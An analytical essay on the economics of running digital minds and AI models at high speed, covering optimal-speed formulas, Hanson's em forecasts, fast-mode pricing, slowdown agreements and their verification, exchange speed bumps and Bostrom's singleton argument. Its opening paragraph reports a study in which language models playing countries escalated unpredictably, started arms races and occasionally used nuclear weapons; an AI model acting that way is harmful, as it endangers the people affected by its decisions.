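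Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) tested the judgement of five language models in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. In each simulation, one model played eight countries, choosing actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear strikes. All five models escalated at times, in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to start arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The models are now old. Every country also moved once per turn, so none could gain by being faster. The study gives a reason to worry about handing military decisions to AI even when the AI has no speed advantage.

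Faster thinking could also make war less likely. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy and his advisers discussed the Soviet missiles in secret for six days before he announced a naval blockade. Many in the group had at first favoured an air strike. Advisers at speed 1,000 could fit six subjective days of discussion into less than nine minutes, which would help in a crisis that left only half an hour to decide.

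But they would still have had to wait for the other side. Khrushchev's first long offer of a settlement took nearly 12 hours to reach Washington and be decoded. An adviser who stayed awake at speed 1,000 would have experienced nearly 500 days without an answer, long enough to conclude that none was coming.

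## Calculating the speed that competition favours

A fast mind may earn more than a slow one from trading, bargaining or politics, but its owner pays more to run it. Under competition, owners should settle on the speed at which a further increase would cost as much as it brings in.

### The best speed for a single job

Suppose a mind at speed *s* earns v·s^α an hour and costs c·s^β an hour. At human speed (s = 1), it earns v and costs c. The exponent α is below 1 because a faster mind spends more of its time waiting for tests, machines and slower partners. The exponent β is 1 if the cost per thought stays flat, and higher if fast thinking costs more per thought.

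Running 1% faster adds about α% to earnings and β% to costs. Profit is highest where these two sums of money are equal:

α·v·s^α = β·c·s^β

Solving for *s* gives the best speed:

s* = (αv / βc)^(1/(β−α))

This works only if β is greater than α. If the two are equal and the mind makes a profit at human speed, its profit rises with speed up to the limit of its hardware.

Suppose a mind running at human speed costs $1 an hour and earns $4, and α is 0.8. If β is 1, its most profitable speed is about 336 times human speed, where it makes a profit of $84 an hour. If β is 2, its most profitable speed is only about 1.5 times human speed, and its profit is $3.28 an hour.

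The ratio of earnings to cost starts at 4 and falls to β/α at the best speed. The answers are so far apart because the ratio reaches β/α much sooner when β is 2 than when β is 1. When β is 1, each doubling of speed lowers the ratio by only 13%, so it takes 8.4 doublings to reach 1.25. When β is 2, each doubling lowers the ratio by 56%, so it reaches 2.5 after little more than half a doubling. The table gives the best speed for other exponents, with v/c still at 4.

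| | β = 1 | β = 1.2 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.7 | 31 | 5.4 | 1.3 |
| α = 0.8 | 336 | 12 | 1.5 |
| α = 0.9 | 366,000 | 39 | 1.7 |

The value of the work matters just as much. When α is 0.8 and β is 1, doubling v/c multiplies the best speed by 32.

An owner who misses the best speed by a little loses much less than these jumps suggest. The $84 mind would still make $73 an hour at half its best speed and $59 at double, but at speed 1,024 it would only break even. Competition would therefore be slow to eliminate minds at speed 200 or 600, but it would quickly bankrupt one at 5,000.

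### When copies compete for the work

The formula assumes that only one mind can fill the job. If copies can share the work and β is 1, two minds at half speed cost the same as one at full speed, and they earn 15% more if α is 0.8. Owners would therefore add slow copies, which would lower pay. Hanson expects copying to bring almost all wages to within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware. If v/c falls from 4 to 2, the best speed drops from 336 to 10.

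Costs that don't depend on speed, such as memory, training and supervision, limit how far the speed falls. Let each mind have a fixed cost of F an hour. Copies keep entering until they only just cover their costs, and the speed that survives is the one with the lowest cost per unit of work:

s = (αF / (β−α)c)^(1/β)

With α at 0.8 and β at 1, the favoured speed is 4F/c. For competition to favour a speed of 1,000, fixed costs would have to be $250 an hour, on top of $1,000 an hour for the thinking itself. Memory would cost far less than $250 an hour, so training, supervision or land would have to make up most of the difference.

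### A prize for being first

Suppose two rival firms each run one of the $84 minds, and whichever mind is faster wins an extra $84 an hour. If both start at speed 336, either firm can take the whole prize by running its mind slightly faster, at almost no cost. The other firm then has the same reason to go faster still. At speed 1,024, the winner makes nothing from its ordinary work and earns only the $84 prize. It would have made the same amount at speed 336 without racing, so neither firm would go beyond 1,024.

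Neither firm can settle on a fixed speed below 1,024 either, because its rival would run slightly faster and win. In the standard solution for such a contest, each firm chooses its speed unpredictably between 336 and 1,024, with an average of about 770. Each makes $84 an hour on average, the same as if there were no prize, because the cost of competing for the prize cancels out the average gain from winning it.

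| Prize per hour | Highest speed worth racing at, β = 1 | Highest speed worth racing at, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 336 | 1.5 |
| $84 | 1,024 | 10 |
| $1,000 | 3,900 | 33 |

This result depends on the rivals being evenly matched. The fastest trading firms in the Swedish data stayed profitable for years, which suggests that their competitors could not simply buy the same speed.

A race to finish a single project is different, because the firm doesn't have to keep the mind running afterwards. In a conference talk, *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, Hanson (2012) imagines two groups racing to produce a piece of software. He expects both to run as fast as possible, spend a lot of money and finish in an instant. Suppose the software takes 10,000 subjective hours at $1 each. If the cost per thought stays flat up to speed 1,000,000, the project costs $10,000 at any speed up to that point,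 and takes 36 seconds at speed 1,000,000. Both groups would go at least that fast. If β is 2 beyond that speed and the prize is $1 million, a group could run 100 times faster still before the project cost as much as the prize, and would finish in about a third of a second.

### Hanson's seven considerations

Hanson's own forecast starts from the same balance of supply and demand. Above the top cheap speed, he thinks costs climb ever more steeply until no mind can go faster, at perhaps a billion times human speed. On the demand side he lists seven considerations:

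1. A mind that controls a body or machine should react about as quickly as the thing it controls can move.
2. Minds that talk to each other often benefit from running at similar speeds.
3. Signal delays limit how far a fast mind can be from the people it talks to.
4. Speed is tempting when a project would otherwise take a large part of the time in which the economy doubles, or when rivals are racing to finish first.
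5. In an important negotiation or argument, a faster mind can out-think the other side.
6. One fast mind can do two closely linked tasks, instead of two minds that have to keep consulting each other.
7. A worker who sleeps and relaxes at high speed is away from the job for less time.

In his talk, Hanson gives an example of a fast boss who replaces many managers. In a firm of 341 people, every four people share a boss, every four of those bosses share another, and so on up to the chief executive. Hanson replaces the 21 people in the top three levels with one em that runs 21 times as fast as everyone else.

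If the cost per thought is the same at every speed, a day off costs the same however fast the worker runs, so fast leisure brings the worker back sooner at no extra cost. In Hanson's example, a worker takes a day off and is back in two minutes. A worker who normally runs at human speed would have to relax at 720 times that speed.

### Why speeds would clump

Since minds that work together want similar speeds, Hanson expects most ems to run at a few standard speeds, each about eight times as fast as the one below. About seven standards would fit between human speed and a million times that. Cities might divide into districts for different speeds, and ems who deal with humans would stay near human speed.

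Suppose a team runs at speed 1,000, and each member spends half their working time talking with the others. If one member moves up to 8,000, the conversations still go at the old pace, so that member works only 1.8 times as fast for eight times the cost. If everyone moves up together, the whole team works eight times as fast for the same eightfold cost. A member therefore has little reason to change speed alone, which explains why ems would clump at a shared speed. But the same would be true if the team had adopted 100 or 10,000, so clumping doesn't explain which speed they would share.

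### Why about 1,000

*Variations* puts the most common speed within a factor of four of 1,000 (250 to 4,000). The book's *Introduction* mentions two advantages of speeds near 1,000: an em can have a century-long career without much retraining, and ems can meet anyone in their city without noticeable delay. At speed 1,000, a century takes 36 days, and Hanson expects the economy to double about once in that time. At speed 250, the economy would double nearly five times during the same career, and many jobs would change before it ended. At speed 4,000, ems could meet without noticeable delay only within about 4 kilometres.

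These two limits make a speed near 1,000 plausible, but a different doubling time or city size would change that estimate. The profit formula does not support it any more firmly. With α at 0.8 and β at 1, values of v/c from 3.8 to 6.6 give speeds from 250 to 4,000, and nobody can predict a future worker's earnings precisely enough to narrow that range.

Hanson expects the first ems to run near human speed and most to move to the faster standard early on. After that, the growth of cities might slowly lower typical speeds, and cheaper computers would not necessarily reverse the decline. *Variations* predicts that wages would fall along with the cost of computing, which would leave v/c about the same, while communication would become more expensive relative to computing.

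Retired ems would run far below the standard speed. When an em is no longer useful, its owner could slow it to a thousandth of its working speed instead of ending it. An em that had run at 1,000 times human speed and cost $1,000 an hour would then run at human speed and cost $1 an hour. The owner could slow it further, until memory made up most of the cost. But like any slow em, it would have fewer subjective years before a war or collapse could destroy its hardware.

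### The objection that everyone should run at the top

In an online discussion, one critic asked why anyone without physical work would run at 1,000 times human speed if cost is proportional to speed up to a million. The critic also questioned the firm with the fast boss, which after the merger has 256 workers and 64 front-line managers at human speed and one chief executive at 21 times human speed. The firm could instead have 16 workers, four managers and one chief executive, all at 16 times human speed. They would do about the same work in the same time, but the firm would need memory for only 21 minds instead of 321.

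This objection is stronger if minds can pause. The best speed of 336 assumes that the owner pays for hardware even while the mind waits. If others can use the processors while the mind is paused, its earnings per hour of hardware paid for rise almost in proportion to its speed. That brings α close to 1, and with β at 1, the best speed is the highest at which the cost per thought stays flat. But Hanson has noted that moving minds between hardware could have substantial switching costs.

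Hanson replied to the critic that faster ems have to be closer together to talk naturally, so they need space in the most expensive part of a city. He argued that this gives them no reason to run faster than their work with others requires. In the talk, he also argues that location would make speed cost extra even if hardware costs rose only in proportion to speed.

The critic answered that fast ems on cheap land would still have millions of others to talk to, and could slow down for occasional conversations with distant ones. To check this, suppose 10 billion minds at speed 1,000 live within comfortable talking distance, which is 15 kilometres at that speed. At ten times the speed, the distance shrinks to a tenth and the area to a hundredth. If the extra speed comes from adding processors, each mind also takes up ten times as much space, so only a thousandth as many fit, or 10 million.

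| Speed | Talking distance | Minds within reach |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 15 km | 10 billion |
| 10,000 | 1.5 km | 10 million |
| 100,000 | 150 m | 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 15 m | 10 |

The numbers at the higher speeds are on the high side, because they assume that buildings stay the same height, and vertical distance counts too. Even so, the critic is right about speed 10,000, and a mind at 100,000 would still have a small town's population to talk to. Crowding becomes a severe problem only near a million. Hanson places the fastest ems on the edges of cities, where they presumably have little need for neighbours.

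Hanson also gave a better reply, that each task involves particular people and that most tasks are due at a particular time, with only minor rewards for finishing much sooner. Having ten million neighbours doesn't help a mind whose one essential colleague lives across the city. The reward for finishing sooner also shrinks quickly as speed rises. A project that needs a month of thinking at human speed takes 43 minutes at speed 1,000. In an economy that doubles every month, no further speed-up could raise the project's value by more than 0.07%. If competition has left the project worth about what it costs, extra speed isn't worth buying if it raises the cost per thought by 0.1%. Land or switching costs could easily add that much.

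Longer projects can justify higher speeds. Ten years of thinking takes 3.7 days at speed 1,000, and avoiding that delay would raise the project's value by almost 9%. Software may involve such long projects, and Hanson imagines very fast individuals or small teams who spend their subjective lifetimes building a single system.

### The objection that few tasks need high speed

Another commenter argued that running an em 1,000 times faster would cost far more than 1,000 times as much, because processors become less efficient at higher speeds. On this view, the highest speeds would suit only a few tasks, just as only a few trading firms find it worth paying for microwave towers and custom chips to save a millisecond. That is probably right, but only above the speed at which adding processors no longer makes an em faster.

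Today's AI services fit this picture better than Hanson's proportional costs. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the model at $40 per million output tokens at standard speed, and *Fast Mode* lists the fast version at $80. If fast mode gives the full 2.5 times the speed, β is about 1.76. In 2025, the Chinese AI company Moonshot offered four times the speed for twice its usual price per token, and in September the price rose to four times the usual (Willison 2025). β was therefore 1.5 before the rise and 2 after it. For a buyer whose α is 0.8 and whose work is worth four times the standard price, the best speed on Claude Fable 5.2 would be only about 1.9 times standard.

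Some buyers still pay much steeper premiums. Xie, Nanos and Kan (2026) report in *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please* that their research firm, SemiAnalysis, spent 80% of its AI budget in April on the fast mode of Claude Opus 4.6, which cost six times the standard price per token. Many of its engineers refused to move to the newer Opus 4.7 because it had no fast mode. By May, the fast mode's output had slowed from over 100 tokens a second to about 70, compared with 40 at standard speed.

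At those speeds, an hour of continuous output costs $3.60 in standard mode and $37.80 in fast mode. With α at 0.8, fast mode is worth the extra cost only if an hour of the model's work at standard speed is worth at least $60. The work could plausibly be worth that much when a well-paid engineer is waiting for the answer, but not when the output is a report that someone will read tomorrow. Xie and colleagues note that it is unclear which speed earns a provider the most, so providers sell several at once.

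### A maximum, a standard or a spread

Differences between jobs should produce a spread of speeds. With α at 0.8 and β at 1, jobs with v/c between 2 and 8 have best speeds from 10 to about 10,700. With β at 1.76, the same jobs have best speeds from 0.9 to 3.8, a much narrower spread.

Two forces would make widely spread speeds cluster: the advantage of sharing a speed with colleagues, and hardware. Hardware has this effect because many different jobs can have the same best speed, the one at which the cost per thought starts to rise. Suppose α is 0.9, β is 1 up to speed 4,000, and β is 2 beyond it. Every job with v/c between about 2.5 and 5.1 then has a best speed of exactly 4,000. The chips would cause this clustering, although it would look like a social convention.

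On present evidence, competition favours a few common speeds rather than the physical maximum for everyone. Minds would run faster for management, long projects and races, and slower for retirement and work with humans. Hanson's figure of 1,000 times human speed is a reasonable guess for one of the common speeds if the cost per thought stays constant up to that speed. If β for human-like minds turns out to be near 2, most would run only slightly faster than people.

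The measurement most likely to change this verdict is α for a whole group that speeds up together. A coding agent working alone gives a poor estimate of it, because the agent's tools stay at their old speed, while a society of fast minds would speed up many of its tools and institutions too. Going by the tool delays Zhu and colleagues recorded, an agent whose model ran six times as fast would finish its work about 1.5 times as fast, which implies an α of only 0.23. A better experiment would run a company of AI agents at several speeds, speed up its software tools to match, and record what the company earned for each hour of hardware it paid for. The critic who wanted everyone at the top would be right if earnings kept rising in proportion to speed while the cost per thought stayed flat.

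## Testing whether an agreement to run slowly would last

If competition favours a speed of 1,000, or even 10, the competing minds might still all prefer a lower one. Rivals who speed up together can cancel each other's gains and still have to pay for the hardware. They could agree to stay slow, but with no outside power to enforce the agreement, each might do better by breaking it.

### A game with two factions

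Suppose two factions, A and B, compete for 100 units of income in each round. If they run at the same speed, they get 50 each. If only one runs fast, it takes 90 of the 100. Running fast costs 30. The table gives A's net income, then B's.

| | B runs slowly | B runs fast |
|---|---|---|
| A runs slowly | 50, 50 | 10, 60 |
| A runs fast | 60, 10 | 20, 20 |

If B runs slowly, A earns 60 by running fast and 50 by running slowly. If B runs fast, A earns 20 by running fast and 10 by running slowly. A therefore earns 10 more by running fast whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both run fast and earn 20 each when they could have earned 50 each by running slowly. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If the factions meet only once, neither can rely on the other's promise to stay slow.

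The result depends on how much a lone fast faction can take. If it could take only 75, it would net 45, which is less than the 50 it gets by staying slow. Its slow rival would keep 25, which is more than the 20 it would get by speeding up too. Each faction would then do best by running slowly whatever the other did, so they wouldn't need an agreement. The dividing line is 80, where the extra income from speeding up equals its cost.

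The game also assumes that speed produces nothing new. If each fast faction created another 40 units of output, two fast factions would earn 60 each and would not want to slow down, though people who wanted change at a human pace might still want them to. A voluntary slowdown is therefore plausible only where speed mostly moves income from one party to another, as in a trading race.

### Repeated play and slow detection

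Factions that meet again and again can punish a cheat. Suppose each runs slowly until it notices the other running fast, and then runs fast for ever. Let δ be the weight a faction gives to the next round compared with this one, and L the number of rounds before anyone notices the cheating. A cheat earns 60 for L rounds and 20 from then on, while an honest faction earns 50 throughout. Honesty pays if

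50 ≥ 60·(1 − δ^L) + 20·δ^L

which simplifies to δ^L ≥ 0.25. In other words, income that arrives when the cheating comes to light must still be worth at least a quarter as much as income today. At 5% interest a year, that allows a delay of 28 years. If money doubled every month, as Hanson suggests it might, it would allow two months.

These limits are too generous because they don't account for what a fast mind can do before anyone notices. At speed 1,000, a week's delay in detection gives the cheat 19 subjective years. The formula assumes that the cheat's income drops to 20 once its rival speeds up, but after 19 years of work it might have much better software or know all its rival's weaknesses. If it could still earn 40 after detection, the threshold would rise from 0.25 to 0.5. If it could earn 50 or more, honesty would not be more profitable, however patient the cheat was. The danger is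 greatest in work that consists only of thinking, because running faster doesn't speed up laboratory experiments.

With weekly inspections and money that doubles every month, a 6% chance of catching a cheat each week is enough to make honesty more profitable than cheating in this game, provided that the cheat gains no lasting advantage.

False alarms are a bigger problem. If inspectors wrongly report cheating in 1% of weeks, and every report permanently ends the agreement, the agreement has a 59% chance of surviving its first year. A milder punishment would help. If the factions detect cheating after one round and respond by running fast for one round before slowing down again, each faction still does better by complying than by cheating, as long as δ is at least a third.

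### More than two parties

In the two-faction game, the cheat takes 40 units from its slow rival. With more rivals, it might take 40 from each of them, because a mind at speed 1,000 can deal with many slow opponents at once. It still pays the 30 for speed only once. With m rivals, the condition becomes

δ^L ≥ 1 − 0.75/m

| Slow rivals | Longest safe delay at 5% interest a year | Longest safe delay if money doubles monthly |
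|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 years | 2 months |
| 3 | 6 years | 13 days |
| 10 | 19 months | 3.4 days |
| 100 | 8 weeks | 8 hours |

The last column assumes the prize stays the same size while money doubles. If the prize grew as fast as the economy, the safe delays would be much longer.

If the cheat can take only 40 units in total, a large group would be tempted to leave the cheating unpunished. Each of 100 rivals would lose only 0.4 units to the cheat, which is easy to overlook, but would lose 30 by running fast to punish it.

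A large group is also more likely to include someone who doesn't care about the future. If each party has a 1% chance per year of becoming that reckless, an agreement between two parties has a 98% chance of lasting the year, while one between 100 parties has a 37% chance.

### What an inspector could see

Power use is the most obvious sign of a fast mind, but it doesn't measure speed. The 10-kilowatt mind from the energy estimates would need 10 megawatts at speed 1,000 if each thought still took the same energy. An inspector could hardly miss that much electricity or the resulting heat. But a thousand of these minds at speed 1 would use the same power and give off the same heat. A limit on power would restrict the total amount of thinking, but the owner could still run one very fast mind instead of many slow ones.

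The inspector would learn more from the amount of memory, because a thousand slow minds need far more of it than one fast mind. A building with many processors and little memory would therefore look suspicious. But a cheat could install extra memory, which might cost little compared with the processors.

The connections between chips would be harder to disguise. A fast mind has to spread its work over many chips that constantly exchange results, while a thousand slow minds can run on separate machines. An agreement could therefore require a delay in every link between chips. In Erdil's example of a language model with 80 layers, the chips pool their results 320 times in each pass through the model. A delay of one millisecond each time would limit the model to about three passes a second. Without techniques such as speculative decoding, that is about three tokens a second, roughly as fast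 as people speak. Inspectors could check the links before the machine was switched on. The delay would not slow a mind small enough to fit on a single chip.

Bostrom and Shulman think society will need to monitor privately owned computers anyway, because minds inside them could be abused or dangerous. They suggest a digital inspector that has full access to the hardware, reports only whether it found a crime, and then discards its memories of the visit. Its source code could be public, so that everyone could check how it works. The inspector could read a mind's speed directly, and so tell one fast mind from many slow ones. It would still have to know where all the computers were, and Bostrom and Shulman warn that cryptography might make some things easier to hide.

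### Trading venues that slowed down

Stock exchanges have already tried slowing trading down. IEX, an American exchange, delays every incoming order by 350 microseconds. This gives "pegged" orders, whose prices automatically follow the wider market, time to update before a fast trader can exploit the old price. The delay is at least 35 times the typical winning margin in London's trading races, but it would seem to last only about a third of a second to a mind at speed 1,000.

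IEX became a national exchange in June 2016 despite fierce resistance from its competitors. The Fiscal Times reported that the head of NYSE's parent company had called IEX's delay "un-American". It also put IEX's early market share at around 2%. By IEX's figures, it handled 4.3% of all US share trading in the third quarter of 2026, and 8.6% of trading on exchanges.

So IEX has survived for ten years among faster venues and roughly doubled its share, but most of that growth is recent. Its share rose by over 70% between 2024 and the first half of 2026, which implies a share of only about 2.4% in 2024. IEX had the delay all along, so something else probably explains much of the rise.

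NYSE opposed IEX's application and then copied its delay. Markets Media's *NYSE American Debuts Speed Bump* reports that NYSE American, a small exchange for smaller companies, introduced the same 350-microsecond delay in July 2017. NYSE (2019) announced in November 2019 that it would remove the delay. In the shares listed there, the average gap between the buying and selling price had widened by 40%, the number of shares offered at the best price had fallen by more than half, and the exchange's share of trading had fallen from 12.1% to 11.5%. These figures don't isolate the effect of the delay, and NYSE also blamed the lack of human market makers (dealers who stand ready to buy and sell), whom it planned to bring back after removing the delay.

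Other venues delay only the traders who accept standing offers, which gives those who posted the offers time to cancel them. *Do speed bumps curb low-latency trading?* (Khapko and Zoican, 2019) lists several of these venues, along with NYSE American and IEX.

| Venue | Introduced or proposed | Who waits | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEX | 2013 | everyone | 350 microseconds |
| Aequitas NEO, Canada | 2015 | those accepting offers | 3–9 milliseconds |
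| TSX Alpha, Canada | 2015 | those accepting offers | 1–3 milliseconds |
| NYSE American | 2017, dropped 2019 | everyone | 350 microseconds |
| Eurex, Germany | 2019 | those accepting offers | 1 or 3 milliseconds |
| Chicago Stock Exchange | proposed, withdrawn 2018 | those accepting offers | 350 microseconds |

Khapko and Zoican also tested whether delays reduce spending on speed. They put 56 management students into groups of three and had them race for a prize over 32 rounds. Before each race, the students could spend some of their money on faster trading. A computer was also trying to withdraw the prize before anyone reached it. With no delay, the students spent 75% of their money on speed. A delay that applied to everyone, including the computer, left their spending about the same, because whoever was first without the delay was still first with it. A delay that applied only to the students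 cut their spending by only about 20%, because they still had to outrun one another.

This is a small experiment with students, but the logic applies to digital minds too. A rule that makes everyone wait a day for an answer doesn't stop them from buying speed to use during that day. To make speed less attractive, a rule has to reduce what the faster party wins.

### Why exchanges keep the race going

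Batch auctions would do more to end the race. An exchange would collect the orders that arrived within a short interval and process them together at a single price, so arriving a microsecond earlier would give a trader no advantage. Budish, Lee and Shim (2024), in *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation*, ask why the big exchanges haven't adopted them.

In the model by Budish and colleagues, exchanges rather than traders are the obstacle to batch auctions. A single exchange that switched would attract all the trading, because investors would no longer lose money to faster traders. It could charge a substantial fee until another exchange copied it and competition pushed fees back to almost nothing. The exchanges would also have lost their income from selling fast data and places near their computers, which Budish and colleagues put at $675–790 million for the main American exchange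 groups in 2015.

Each exchange would therefore gain by switching alone, but all of them would lose if they all switched. They can avoid this by leaving things as they are, as long as

ρ·Π ≤ F

holds for every exchange. Here Π is what a lone innovator would earn per period, F is what an exchange earns from selling speed, and ρ is the share of all future value that arrives before rivals can copy the change. With three exchange groups and six fast trading firms, the model lets the exchanges keep at most 30% of the money from races, or 10% each if they split it equally. A lone innovator would get more than five-sixths. At 5% interest, the arrangement could then hold only if rivals were able to copy an innovator within about two and a half years.

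This is the slowdown game with the roles reversed. The exchanges' unspoken agreement is to keep racing, and the "cheat" is whichever exchange ends the race. The model is encouraging for voluntary restraint because it shows how a few firms that can see and copy one another's moves might keep an arrangement going for years without a contract, but the same mechanism can equally preserve a wasteful race. The condition also has to hold for every exchange, so the one that earns least from speed is the most likely to break the agreement. The Chicago Stock Exchange, which had very little income from speed, proposed its delay in 2017. Larger exchanges opposed the proposal, and NYSE's parent group bought the exchange and withdrew it.

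Budish and colleagues think a small incentive could get exchanges to adopt batch auctions without a mandate. For example, regulators could ban imitation for one or two years so that the first exchange to switch can profit from it. A slowdown among digital minds might also need only a small change in incentives, provided that some authority can make that change for everyone.

### Anthropic's training delay

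In November 2026, Anthropic slowed down on its own. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that chief executive Dario Amodei announced the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a language model, by at least six weeks. Anthropic wanted the time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. The company will also try waiting 14 days before using each new leading model for research on improving future ones.

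This delay affects when models are developed, not how fast they run. Anthropic is building its next model later, but it still sells a fast mode for its existing models. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines "pacing" as controlling when AIs above a given level of capability are developed. A country could do that while its existing AIs ran as fast as the hardware allowed.

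The case is still useful, because the temptation to let someone else go slowly is similar. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race between American companies that are rarely more than a few months apart. But *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small partly because research continues during the delay. The 14-day wait would have a larger effect if Anthropic kept it up, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

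Anthropic has shown that a company will accept some delay without a promise from its rivals, but not that a company would accept a large loss. Nobody yet knows whether rivals will respond by slowing down or by catching up. Many people in the industry doubt that one company can slow down much on its own. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that competition puts every company and country under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together.

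### Bostrom's case for a single power

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the general argument against voluntary restraint in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He feared that competition among uploads would favour those that gave up leisure, play or even consciousness to become more productive. He was not writing about speed, but his argument applies to any restraint that makes a group less competitive.

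A country can use taxes or bans to stop selection among its own citizens, but if these lower its output, countries without them will outgrow it, and selection starts again between countries. A government that foresees this may drop the rule before it has lost anything. Bostrom concludes that only a "singleton" could control such selection, meaning a world order with a single decision-making power at the top and no outside competitors. It could be a world government, a stable alliance, or even an enforceable shared moral code.

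In the two-faction game, such a power would only need to impose a tax of slightly more than 10 on running fast. A lone fast faction would then earn less than the 50 it could get by slowing down, and two fast factions would each earn less than the 10 that either could get by slowing down. Running slowly would therefore be best whatever the other faction did. Bostrom also prefers a tax to a ban, because the most valuable uses can pay it and continue. But if only A's government collects the tax, A slows down and earns 10 while B runs fast and earns 60.

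The argument is strongest over long periods. Repeated play can keep two patient factions honest for decades, but only while both stay patient. If each has a 1% chance a year of turning reckless, their agreement has only about a 37% chance of lasting 50 years. At speed 1,000, those who broke it could copy themselves, spend their gains and recruit others before a slow parliament met.

### How slow groups could survive

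Bostrom's argument depends on restraint making a group less productive, but a speed limit doesn't always do that. In the earlier profit example, a mind at half its best speed made 87% of the maximum profit, while a mind at three times its best speed made almost nothing. A country that kept its minds somewhat below the best speed would lose a little profit each year, and it might gain on rivals who overspent in a race for status or a small prize.

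A slow group that falls behind won't necessarily disappear. Bostrom distinguishes between losing everything to a competitor and keeping what one has while one's share of the total shrinks. He considers the second outcome a disaster too, because others would use up resources that could have supported better lives. But people who only want to keep living at a human pace might be content with it, as long as their property was safe.

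The law can also decide which groups are competitive. Bostrom accepts this and wants to use it. In a modest example, the slow exchange IEX can survive because American rules make faster exchanges deal with it. An exchange may not carry out a trade at a worse price than the best one on offer elsewhere, so faster exchanges can't simply ignore a better price at IEX.

However, IEX operates under a regulator with authority over all its American competitors. This fits Bostrom's argument, since the regulator acts as the single power within that market, but we can infer little from it about countries with no authority above them. Between rival states, Bostrom is probably right wherever speed brings a lasting gain in output or military strength. The slow side can survive without a world government if speed brings only a slightly larger share of a fixed prize.

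He also allows that less productive groups might survive a struggle by joining the winning alliance, if advanced minds could prove that they were permanently committed to it. He counts the resulting alliance as a kind of singleton. That definition is so broad that it might also cover a treaty among a few powers, with inspectors who could open every data centre. The disagreement is then mostly about how much central power enforcement takes, rather than whether enforcement is necessary.

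### When energy runs short

In the very long run, scarce energy could favour slow minds even if no law limited their speed. The physicist Freeman Dyson considered how life might continue in a universe that keeps expanding and cooling. *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* (Krauss and Starkman, 2000) explains that he assumed the energy supply would be finite and subjective time would pass more slowly for a colder mind. On his assumptions, a mind at a tenth of the temperature thinks a tenth as fast and uses a tenth as much energy per thought, so a given store of energy allows ten times as much thinking.

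Very cold minds have trouble getting rid of their waste heat, so Dyson proposed that they hibernate for long periods and keep radiating heat while they slept. He calculated that a society could experience unlimited subjective time this way on a finite amount of energy, but Krauss and Starkman disputed this. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) notes that the scheme fails if the universe's expansion keeps accelerating, as it now appears to be doing. Slower thinking can still make a store of energy last longer, even if it can't make it last forever.

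It also changes the incentive to cheat. Suppose two minds share a store of energy that would give each of them 50 subjective years at speed 1, and one of them doubles its speed.

| Energy per thought | Subjective years for the faster mind | Subjective years for the slower mind |
|---|---|---|
| The same at every speed | 67 | 33 |
| Proportional to speed | 40 | 20 |

If energy per thought is the same at every speed, the faster mind gains by using up the store before its rival can. Under Dyson's rule, the faster mind gets only 40 years instead of 50, because it wastes energy by running hot. Neither mind then has a reason to speed up alone, so an agreement to stay slow would last without enforcement. But if both started at speed 2, they would have to slow down together, because each would get 25 years at that speed and a mind that dropped to speed 1 alone would get only 20.

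This works only if the minds care about how much thinking they get in total, and if neither can seize the whole store. *Running Hot* (2021), a short story, imagines a civilisation that slows down in tenfold steps to save energy, but keeps a few hundred people in each star system running fast in case of emergency. Those guards could overpower everyone near them. In the story, the distance between stars gives other systems time to wake their own defenders, but it would not protect slow minds in the same city as the guards.
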